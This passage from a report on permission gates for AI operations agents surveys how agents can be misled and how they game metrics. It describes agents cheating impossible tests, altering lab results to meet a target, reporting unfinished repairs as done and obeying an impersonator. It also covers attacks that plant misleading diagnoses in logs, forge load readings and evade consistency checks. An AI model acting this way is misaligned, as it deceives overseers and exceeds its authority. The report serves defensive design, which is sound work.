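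The method balances this risk against a penalty for lost functions. The researchers label each operation must-have, nice-to-have or optional, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Disabling an operation removes its full weight, while restricting rights over the records it uses removes at most 75 percent of it. The penalty is the share of the total weight lost, from 0 to 1. The ambulance scenario has three operations of each kind, with a total weight of 5.4. Disabling an optional one, such as printing a report, adds 0.3 / 5.4, or about 0.056, to the penalty. The method never disables a must-have operation, such as adjusting the care plan.

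A solver then looks for the set of permissions with the smallest penalty at each successively lower level of risk. It found 21 options for the ambulance, including these:

| Permissions in the ambulance | Residual risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No new restrictions | 0.326 | 0 |
| All nine operations, with diagnoses and radiology images read-only | 0.277 | 0.066 |
| All nine operations, with tighter rights over most records | 0.168 | 0.359 |
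| Only the three must-have operations | 0.085 | 0.806 |

The third option cuts the risk by 48 percent without disabling any operation. In the other two healthcare scenarios, the method cut risk by 23 and 24 percent before it had to disable any operation. In the ambulance, least-privilege roles left a risk of 0.288 at a penalty of 0.167, while the method achieved a lower risk at a penalty of 0.066. The method offered a better trade-off than least-privilege roles in all six scenarios, three of them industrial, and beat simple context-based rules in five.

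These gains may be larger than a real organization would see. The scenarios initially grant the right to delete every record, so some of the reduction comes from removing rights that an organization could withhold permanently. The likelihoods, sensitivities and weights come from the literature and expert judgment. The researchers did not simulate attacks, and no specialists in health care or industrial control independently reviewed the results.

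The penalty also measures lost functions rather than the harm from losing them. Under the strictest option, the physician in the ambulance can't request a consultation, which could matter a great deal to the patient. Alnour and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions can themselves create safety risks and suggest modeling those risks or adding an emergency override.

Alnour and colleagues' labels would transfer easily to the web shop. An operation can be must-have in one situation and optional in another, so the shop might label rollbacks must-have and routine patching optional during an incident, and do the reverse on a quiet night. But the method can only remove permissions, so the agent's role would have to include rollbacks from the start.

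The shop would also have to do the calculation in advance. Finding the full set of options took 22 to 69 seconds in the healthcare scenarios, and an administrator then had to choose one. Alnour and colleagues suggest approving one option ahead of time for each recurring situation. They leave that choice to people because the restrictions can affect patient care and physical processes.

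## False readings and how to resist them

If an agent's permissions depend on a reading, anyone who can change the reading can influence the permissions, a weakness that rules based only on identity don't have. The web shop approves a drain only when load is low enough, so an attacker who makes a busy server group look idle could get a drain approved at noon without stealing the agent's credential or editing the shop's policy.

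### False calm and false alarm

A false reading that makes conditions look better than they are (false calm) lets an agent keep permissions it should have lost. A false alarm makes conditions look worse and takes permissions away from a useful agent. An attacker who controls an agent would usually want false calm, while an attacker who has caused an outage might want a false alarm that stops the agent from repairing it.

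A false alarm can also widen permissions if the rules loosen in an emergency. An attacker who faked an incident might get the web shop's agent to roll back, without approval, to an older release with a known security flaw.

If state rules can only narrow the agent's role, even a perfect forgery gives the agent nothing outside it. Within the role, the risk depends on what the attacker can influence:

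| What the attacker can influence | Possible result | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Text in requests that the shop logs | Software that reads the logs misjudges a problem | Replace outsiders' text before anything reads it |
| The number of failed requests | False alarm | Count only failures that affect real customers |
| One of several load readings | False calm or false alarm, if the rule uses an average | Use the median or the highest reading |
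| Several related readings | A false picture that passes consistency checks | Protect enough of the readings |
| The connection that carries the readings | Old, altered or missing readings | Signatures, time stamps and a default for missing readings |

### Misleading text in the logs

Outsiders can affect what a monitoring system records without breaking into it. When a request fails, a well-designed program logs enough detail for an engineer to find out why. That detail often includes text the sender supplied, such as a username or a web address. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

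Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) showed in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that text planted in telemetry could steer operations agents towards harmful repairs. Their simulated attackers had no login, no inside knowledge of the system and no way to edit or delete its records. They caused errors through the public website so that the telemetry would record some of their text. This text gave a plausible but false explanation for the errors and recommended a repair that would make the system easier to attack.

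The researchers tested two agent designs on a social network, an online shop and a hotel reservation site, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attackers tried to make the agent do one of three things: add a malicious software source, return to a version with a known security flaw, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the agent's repair matched the one the attackers wanted. The researchers checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

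The attack succeeded in 90 percent of trials:

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel reservation site | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

On the hotel site, the only text outsiders could get into the telemetry was the web address they requested, and the system garbled their message when it encoded the address. Recording less of what outsiders write therefore reduced the risk but left most of it in place.

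The attack depended on text that sounded like a normal diagnosis. When the researchers replaced that text with ten standard attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, none worked, and the agent recognized over half of the attempts as malicious. Of three programs designed to detect malicious instructions, two missed every tailored message and the third caught 15 percent.

A person reviewing the repair might not notice the problem either. The agents often expanded the false explanation with accurate details that outsiders had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. These details would make the repair look better researched than it was.

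### Removing outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends test requests containing a harmless marker and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. From then on, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original records.

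When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. They also gave the agent 12 tasks involving ordinary faults, running each three times, to find out whether it needed the missing text. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

This test used the same attacks as before, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against attackers who adapted to it. The defence could also miss a field during setup or fail on records with no regular structure. It doesn't protect against an attacker who reaches the agent another way, such as by installing a malicious tool.

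### What carries over to a permission gate

The 90 percent success rate that Pasquini and colleagues report measures how often they misled an agent's diagnosis, so it doesn't show how often outsiders could fool a permission gate that compares a load figure with 70 percent. Such a gate doesn't read explanations in the logs, so persuasive text would have no effect on it. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of operations agents, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) find fairly strong evidence for agents that diagnose problems and much thinner evidence for agents that make changes. They caution against treating a principle from one setting as already tested in the other.

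The finding that outsiders can affect telemetry through a public website still applies here. In the experiment, an alert went off when an application returned more than 100 errors in a minute, and the attackers could trigger it by sending requests that failed. If a permission had depended on that alert, outsiders could have switched the permission off.

Suppose the web shop receives 1,000 requests a minute and one fails. An outsider then sends 100 requests a minute for pages that don't exist. The failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 101 / 1,100, or about 9.2 percent. With a 99.9 percent reliability target, this is a burn rate of about 92, far above the alert threshold of 14.4. The agent would lose any permission tied to that threshold, even though no customer had noticed a problem.

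AIOpsShield wouldn't prevent this, because it changes the text of the error records and not their number. The shop could instead ignore requests for missing pages and count failures at checkout, but it would then be slower to notice a release that broke the links to its product pages.

False calm is harder for outsiders to produce, because they can add records but can't remove any. They can still lower a failure rate by adding successful requests. If 100 of 1,000 requests are failing, 9,000 extra successful ones would lower the rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. The extra traffic would also raise the load, so a rule that checked both failure rate and load might still refuse a drain. A rule could also use the number of failed orders, which extra successful requests can't reduce.

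### When a model turns logs into a signal

Misleading text directly threatens the gate if one of its signals comes from a language model that reads logs. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, asked GPT-4o-mini to label log entries as malicious or harmless. When attackers' requests contained a forged note from security staff, the model labelled 68 percent of the malicious entries harmless. If the web shop used those labels as its threat signal, attackers could lower the threat reading during an attack just by adding text to their requests.

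Marking the log fields as untrusted data reduced the figure to 15 percent. Adding a keyword filter gave 22 percent, but each test had only 120 malicious entries, so the difference may be due to chance. Summaries were easier to manipulate. With a forged marker for the end of the log, 96 percent of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or accepted the attackers' conclusion. The filter reduced this to 27 percent. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the rates for current models may be much lower.

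A model can also raise too many alarms. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models as incident responders given misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 acted to contain an attack in all 40 episodes, with a false positive rate of 82.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5 percent of episodes, with a false positive rate of 45 percent. All the models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, so their weakness was restraint rather than detection. An operator who let such a model withdraw other agents' permissions could lose useful agents whenever someone planted suspicious evidence.

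One remedy is to ask a person when the evidence is ambiguous. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that pairs a policy that looks for threats with a more conservative one, and treats disagreement as a reason to involve a person. On a dataset of attacks on connected devices, the system had a false positive rate of 1.8 percent, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three earlier systems. But an attacker who can deliberately create ambiguity could also fill the approval queue.

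### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both old by now. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models in April 2026, including some newer ones. Shah planted harmful commands in cloud logs and asked each model to investigate, with tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. Each model faced 32 attacks five times:

| Model | Trials in which it tried to run the planted command |
|---|---|
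| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |

Shah's test used different attacks from Pasquini and colleagues', so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. The choice of model made a large difference in Shah's test. But even Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of trials, and it tried none on logs without an attack, so the planted text still seems to have affected what it did.

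Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the rate below 2 percent for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30 percent of trials. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when it appeared outside a log.

Labs have released stronger models since April, and they may resist these attacks better.

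### Forged names, devices and locations

Zero trust systems also rely on signals about the requester, such as a device's health or location. Software on the device itself often reports its health, so an attacker who controls the device may be able to fake a report that every patch is current. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a related case in which the forged signal was a name. Someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent compared user ID numbers and noticed the deception. In a new private channel, it relied on the name and the tone of the conversation, and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access.

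The agent had access to a more reliable signal but didn't use it everywhere. The same could happen with device health if one service checks the company's own record of the device and another accepts whatever the device reports. For an operations agent, a false device report could hide a compromised machine, but it would take a false load reading to make an overloaded server group look idle.

### Comparing several readings

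A simple defence against a false load reading is to measure the same load in several ways. Suppose the web shop gets three readings for one server group: one from the servers, one from the load balancer that distributes traffic, and one from the network equipment. The first two show 92 and 91 percent, and an attacker has changed the third to 20. The mean is

*(92 + 91 + 20) / 3 ≈ 68 percent*

while the median, the middle value, is 91 percent. If the limit is 80 percent, a rule based on the mean would allow more work on the group and a rule based on the median would refuse it.

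The median can withstand *f* false readings only if there are at least 2*f* + 1 readings in total, so that more than half are honest. At most half the readings can be below the median, and at most half above it, so the honest ones can't all be on one side. The median therefore falls within the range of the honest readings. With three readings, the shop can tolerate one forgery but not two, because the median of 92, 20 and 20 is 20.

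Even one forged reading can change the decision when the honest readings fall on both sides of the limit. If the limit is 80 and the honest readings are 79 and 83, a forged 20 makes the median 79, which is under the limit, and a forged 99 makes it 83, which is over it. A lower limit or a wider safety margin makes such close cases less dangerous.

The median gives equal protection against false calm and false alarm, but an operator may care more about one of them. With three readings, the attacker would have to forge this many:

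| Reading the rule uses | To create false calm | To create a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 3 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 1, if it is low enough | 1, if it is high enough |

The shop could use the highest reading for routine drains, since a false alarm only delays a patch. The median is probably better for moving customers off a failing group, because refusing that move also does harm.

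These figures assume that the readings are independent measurements of the same thing. The loads on groups A, B and C are measurements of different things, since one group can really be at 20 percent while the others are busy. Three agents that read the same log don't give independent readings. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) lists agents sharing a false assumption as a failure mode of automated operations.

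### False readings that agree with each other

When readings measure different things, the operator can still check whether they are consistent with each other. A power grid's control center, for example, has more meters than unknown quantities, so it can use the extra readings to look for errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011) that an attacker who knows how the grid is configured can get false readings past this check.

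In the simplified linear model they studied, the meter readings are

*z = Hx + e*

Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities describing the grid's state, and *z* is the list of readings. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, and *e* is ordinary meter error. The control center calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the readings this estimate predicts, *Hx̂*, and suspects bad data if their overall difference from the actual readings, ‖*z − Hx̂*‖, is above a limit.

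Now suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best fit moves from *x̂* to *x̂ + c*, and the difference becomes

*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂*

This equals the difference before the attack. The test gives the same result however large *c* is, because the false readings describe a state the grid could be in.

The web shop can have the same problem. Suppose only groups A and B are in service, and the shop has a load reading for each and one for their total. All three are percentages of what one group can handle. The consistency check is whether A and B add up to the total:

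| Readings | Group A | Group B | Total | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90 | 88 | 178 | 0 |
| Attacker lowers A | 50 | 88 | 178 | 40 |
| Attacker lowers A and the total | 50 | 88 | 138 | 0 |

The check catches the first forgery but not the second. In Liu and colleagues' notation, *c* is (−40, 0) and *Hc* is (−40, 0, −40).

They also proved that with *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than *m − n* meters can always find an error that passes the test. The shop has three meters and two unknowns, so controlling any two meters is enough. For example, an attacker who couldn't change the total reading could lower A by 40 and raise B by 40.

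Far fewer meters may be enough in a large system, because each quantity affects only a few of them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to change a chosen quantity by a chosen amount. The number of meters in a system therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard the system is to deceive.

The check also has to tolerate ordinary error, and attackers can use that tolerance. If the shop accepts a mismatch of up to 5, someone who controls only group A's meter could make a load of 75 look like 70.

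Liu and colleagues did not consider the attack an immediate threat to power grids. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which power companies guard closely. Many meters are in protected places, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The web shop is less protected in these ways. Anyone can guess that the loads of two groups add up to the total, and an automatic gate may act before an engineer looks at the readings.

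The best remedy is to protect enough meters that their readings determine the state on their own. In the shop, protecting any two meters is enough. If the attacker can't change A or the total, then changing B always causes a mismatch. This is cheaper than protecting every meter, but the operator has to choose the right ones.

### Where a reading came from

Digital signatures can protect a reading on its way to the decision point. If the load balancer signs each total it sends, an attacker on the network can't alter the figure without invalidating the signature. Each signed reading must also include the time it was taken, or the attacker could save a genuine reading from 3 a.m. and send it again at noon.

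A signature shows who sent a reading but not whether the reading is true. If an attacker controls group A's servers, those servers will sign the false 50 just as they would the true 90. A signed log can also contain an outsider's misleading text, because the program that signed the log did receive that text.

Many systems lack even this much protection. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, points out that common telemetry formats for agents have no field that ties a record to a signer and no way to prove that a set of records is complete. Numbering signed records consecutively would help the shop notice if somebody removed an error report.

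Separate collection paths protect against a compromised monitoring server. If all three readings of a group's load pass unsigned through one server, an attacker who controls it can forge all three, and the median offers no more protection than a single reading. Signing each reading at its source would stop the server from changing it. Without separate administrator accounts, one stolen password could give access to every source.

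Some fields within a single record are more trustworthy than others. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, separate the fields that a cloud provider fills in itself from those that record whatever the user sent, such as file names. Their system for investigating intrusions uses only the provider's fields to decide which events belong together. They also propose shortening users' text and marking it as data before a model reads it, but their prototype doesn't do this yet.

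*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar distinction to actions. An agent may read and quote text that outsiders can write, but that text can't determine which tool the agent uses or whether an action counts as approved. In the web shop, the agent might check the calendar after reading in a log that a change freeze had ended, but only the calendar entry could lift the restriction.

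Labels that show where text came from also help models, but not enough to make them reliable. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models pairs of tasks that were identical except for one fact about authority. In one pair, a memo from either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider asked the agent to send out a client's contact list. A model passed a pair only if it acted in the authorized case and refused in the other. Without labels, the models passed 5.8 percent of pairs. With source labels and a list of the user's permissions, they passed 49 percent.

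A perfect check outside the model would have raised this only to 63 percent, because the models failed to complete 37 percent of the authorized requests. Siu and colleagues still conclude that authorization checks belong in the software around the model. They also assumed that attackers couldn't forge the labels, so a real system would have to protect the labels.

A gate's own settings need protection too. *RATION* (2026) describes an access control system that checks the risk of each tool call an agent makes. In one of the paper's tests, the attacker changed a billing tool's description instead of the calls, adding a false rule about rounding up. The agent requested the right customer's bill, received the correct amount of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. Restoring the tool descriptions from a trusted copy reduced the success rates of two kinds of attack from 12.0 and 15.7 percent to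 1.2 percent. In the web shop, an attacker could similarly raise the 70 percent load limit to 95 without changing any load readings, so signatures on the readings wouldn't reveal the change.

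## When the metric is gamed

A permission gate can allow an action it should block, even when the reading it relies on is accurate, if that reading no longer reflects the condition it stands for. Suppose the web shop's agent may drain servers only while fewer than 0.1 percent of requests fail. Anything that lowers that percentage can preserve the permission, even if customers are having as much trouble as before. Signatures and extra meters don't help, because the readings are already accurate.

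### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A permission gate uses a measure for control. Before the shop had a gate, its engineers used the failure rate only for information. Now the gate also uses it to determine what the agent may do, so it matters whether the rate is above or below the limit.

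Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can stop tracking its goal. All four can occur in operations:

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | An agent repeats a refused request until a reading happens to fall below the limit |
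| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | A server group at 0 percent load looks idle but has crashed |
| Causal | The operator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal | Hourly restarts keep memory use low, so it no longer shows whether a program has a leak |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A team calls an outage minor so that it can publish a release |

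The regressional variant can occur without intent to cheat. Suppose draining group B would really leave the other groups at 72 percent, just over the limit of 70, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single reading then has about a 25 percent chance of falling below 70. If the agent asks ten times and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one request passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because every inexact measure has some error. The shop can still reduce it by averaging readings over several minutes.

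*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Hourly restarts would be an example of the weak form if customers never noticed them, and of the strong form if each restart interrupted orders.

### Diluting the error rate

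Suppose 100 of the shop's 50,000 requests in an hour fail. The failure rate is 0.2 percent, twice the limit, so the agent may not drain servers. The agent then starts loading a status page about 17 times a second to find out whether the shop is recovering. In the next hour, customers again send 50,000 requests and 100 again fail, but the agent has added 60,000 successful ones:

*100 / (50,000 + 60,000) ≈ 0.09 percent*

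The agent regains its permission, although no customer is better off.

Other measures are harder to dilute. Suppose the 50,000 requests come from 5,000 customers and include 2,000 orders. All 100 failures are failed orders, and they affect 80 customers. The shop could count affected customers, count only orders, or weight each request by importance, with an order worth 100 ordinary requests:

| Measure | Before the status checks | After |
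|---|---|---|
| Requests that failed | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Requests that failed, weighted by importance | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Customers with at least one failure | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Orders that failed | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Each measure would need its own limit, and each has weaknesses. Thousands of new accounts would lower the share of affected customers, and successful test orders would lower the share of failed orders. Giving status checks a weight of zero would keep the weighted figure at 4.0 percent.

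Ordinary users distort failure rates too. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) found that 1 percent of the active users of one of Google's office applications made 62 percent of the requests. In another case, a third-party program kept retrying failed requests for a few users with large mailboxes. This made email look much less reliable for a customer with more than 100,000 users, most of whom had no problem. Failure rates can also be too low during an outage, because people who give up stop sending requests that would fail.

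Google's remedy is a measure called user uptime. After a successful request, it counts the service as up for that user until their next request. After a failed one, it counts the service as down. It ignores gaps longer than a cutoff, which is 30 minutes for Gmail. Google then adds up the times for all users:

*user uptime = total time up / (total time up + total time down)*

Under this measure, an account that sends 60,000 requests in an hour can add at most one hour of uptime. If the shop's 5,000 customers were each active for 12 minutes, together they would add 1,000 hours, so the status checks would make almost no difference.

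The measure needs detailed logs for each user. Google took about a year to introduce it across its office applications, mostly because engineers had to decide which operations should count. *User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021) describes how Pinterest uses the measure, and lists among the faults of ordinary success rates that they weight every request equally.

Comparing measures can also reveal when one has stopped working. In a 30-day record of Google Drive that included about three weeks of trouble, the success rate and user uptime moved together until day 18, then diverged. Engineers found that an attempted repair had introduced a second fault. If two of its own measures suddenly diverged, the web shop could ask a person before restoring permissions.

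### When an agent changes the signal that governs it

The agent's status checks created a feedback loop by changing the reading that determined its permissions. Such a loop can also take permissions away. If the agent tests a broken checkout 200 times and every test fails, the failure rate rises from 0.2 percent (100 / 50,000) to about 0.6 percent (300 / 50,200), and the agent could lose a permission it needs for the repair. The shop can break both loops by labeling the agent's requests and leaving them out of the count.

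The effects of a repair are harder to separate out. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, with a loop that only restarted programs. The restarts cleared the alert but left the defect in place. If the web shop closed an incident whenever its alert cleared, such a loop would also restore the agent's permission for routine drains.

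An agent can cause the same problem by doing what someone asked. Suppose an alert goes off whenever more than 1 percent of requests fail, and it has woken engineers every night for harmless reasons. They ask the agent to reduce the false alarms, and it raises the threshold to 5 percent. A month later, a bad release makes 3 percent of requests fail. No alert goes off, so nobody opens an incident, and the gate keeps applying the rules for normal operation.

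Agents may also assume a repair is finished because an alarm has stopped. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which agents tried to repair live applications. In 756 of the failed trials, the agent declared the work finished while the service was still outside its normal limits. In about half of these, the agent had made no forbidden changes and all its changes had lasted. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing, and sometimes the agent had fixed the cause but not the damage.

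In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues made a database fault return about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after a test that happened to succeed just before the fault came back. The agents were overconfident but showed no sign of trying to deceive anyone.

### Trust scores rebuilt by harmless work

Trust scores have a similar weakness when they are based on the agent's own actions. In an on-off attack, a participant alternates between good and bad behavior, using the good periods to repair its reputation. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes a computer that sends its neighbors both intact and damaged pieces of video. The attack exploits the fact that such systems must tolerate some accidental damage. In the paper, a score counts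 as resistant if bad pieces lower it by more than the same number of good pieces raise it.

That condition doesn't stop an attacker whose good actions far outnumber the harmful ones. In AgentCap, an agent needs 111 normal outcomes to undo two anomalies. Suresh and Gao count outcomes rather than time, so an agent that read metrics five times a second could undo them in about 22 seconds.

A long record can make the problem worse. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system shared by several agents, which stops an agent from writing or deleting if its trust falls below 0.3. A consistent write adds 0.01 to the score and flagged content subtracts 0.03, but every change shrinks as the agent's history grows:

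*change = signal / (1 + 0.01 × number of earlier signals)*

By this formula, a new agent with a score of 1 would lose its write access after 27 flagged items in a row. An agent with the same score and 1,000 earlier signals could produce about 290 before losing access. Each new signal changes the score less as the record grows. This is meant to keep scores stable, but it also lets an agent with a long harmless record do more damage before the system responds.

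A score is harder to game if it recovers slowly, and *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) argues that it should recover only after a long period of honest behavior. But honest agents make mistakes too, so *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) tries to distinguish temporary errors from disguised attacks.

The kind of work that earns trust also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that agents could build a reputation by choosing low-risk tasks. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a separate score for each field of work, which changes only after an outside party judges the outcome. For high-stakes decisions, the score is the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, so 10 correct results out of 10 give 0.72 and 100 out of 100 give 0.96.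 Under this scheme, reading metrics wouldn't earn the shop's agent the right to drain servers.

The design has a loophole that lets an agent raise a low score by doing nothing. Each score drifts halfway to 0.5 every 30 days so that old records don't count forever. An agent with a score of 0.1 could therefore sit idle for a month and come back with 0.3. The shop could let good scores fade with time but require new evidence before a bad one improves.

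### Outages that people call minor

Some signals depend on people who have a stake in the result. Hauer and colleagues write that a severe outage at Google may lead to a temporary freeze on new versions, while a milder one has lesser consequences. A team with a release due on Friday has a reason to call Wednesday's outage minor, or to record it as two small ones. An engineer who wants the agent to roll back a release without approval has a reason to declare an incident when nothing serious is wrong. Hauer and colleagues do not report anyone abusing the freeze policy.

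Manheim and Garrabrant connect cases like these to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Sharp thresholds add to this pressure. Google's service agreement for its office applications counted downtime only when more than 5 percent of requests failed, so a team could avoid any recorded downtime by arguing that the failure rate was 4.9 percent rather than 5.1.

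The shop could calculate an incident's severity from the time customers spent without service, which rises gradually. Engineers would still need to correct the result when the measure misses something. The shop could let anyone raise the severity, but lowering it would need approval from someone outside the team that wants the release.

### Evidence that agents alter measurements

AI agents sometimes satisfy a metric without doing the work it is meant to measure. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 percent of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent. Each time, the agent wrote code that treated the faulty test as a special case. No agent tampered with the tests or the grading software.

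A single sentence in the instructions made a large difference to Sonnet 5.5 on a set of 60 impossible tasks:

| What the added sentence told the agent | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Agents given a performance target have broken rules to meet it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces where meeting a target conflicted with a rule. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 percent for nine models. In one run, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only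 30, so it changed the laboratory results of 25 others to make them qualify. The rates cover several kinds of violation, and the researchers built loopholes into some of the scenarios. The models also predate the current generation.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may make such exploits more common. *SpecBench* (2026) cites another benchmark in which this training raised the rate from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

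Evidence from operations work is less clear. Fu and colleagues asked four AI judges to look for attempts to pass the checks without a proper repair, such as a temporary recovery. The judges put 0 to 3.2 percent of trials in the most serious category but found 15 to 68 percent at least somewhat suspicious. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that some agents setting up software invented missing components to pass the setup checks. Telling the agents not to do this reduced the problem but did not end it.

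None of these experiments put a permission gate in front of the agent. Studies of gates have mostly left out the agent's incentive to game them. Shihab and colleagues used simulated scores with no agent, and Suresh and Gao tested their settings by measuring how many anomalies it took to restrict an agent. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) discusses an attacker that behaves well at first to gain trust, and argues that checking each message as well as the score would expose it. But the score in that paper determines which messages agents believe, not which changes they may make to a live system.

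It is therefore unclear how often an agent would manipulate a load or failure reading to get a permission back. The rate could be lower than in the programming tests, because an agent that can't drain a group can usually still finish its work by waiting or asking a person. But it could be higher for an agent under pressure to end an outage quickly.

### Keeping measures independent of the agent

An obvious precaution is to deny the agent write access to the readings and thresholds that determine its permissions. Fu and colleagues gave their agents read-only access to logs and metrics, and set the limits for a healthy service before any trial began. This would stop the shop's agent from raising an alert threshold on its own, but the agent could still dilute the failure rate with status checks or clear an alert with restarts.

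Independent outcome measures address those cases. After each repair, Fu and colleagues kept sending traffic for three minutes and checked response times and failures. They also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had left protected data alone. All 11 false reports in the test with the returning fault failed these checks. The web shop could require similar evidence before closing an incident, although restarting a live service as a test is risky.

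The measure should also count problems whose symptoms have disappeared. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), another benchmark for operations agents, counts every fault it introduces, even if the symptoms vanish before the next measurement. In production, nobody has a complete list of faults, but an incident could stay in the count until someone finds its cause.

Reviewing what the agent did can catch methods that fixed rules miss. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge found all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the agent's recorded actions found 27. The agents admitted the special case every time they were asked for a final report, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never mentioned it unprompted. The shop could therefore ask its agent to explain each repair, then check the answer against a log the agent can't edit.

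Changes to thresholds need their own review, even when they look like routine maintenance. If the agent proposed raising the alert limit from 1 to 5 percent, an engineer could replay past incidents to find which ones the new limit would have missed. Ghosh's software won't start an experiment if its rules differ from a registered version. A gate could check its limits the same way, so that no change takes effect until someone has approved it.

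Even a well-reviewed check may do nothing. *When Errors Become Narratives*, a 2026 study of silent failures in a working agent system, reports that 67 checks had run for months without testing anything. It recommends breaking the rules on purpose to confirm that the checks respond. The shop could send its gate a drain request with a test reading of 95 percent and confirm that the gate rejects it.
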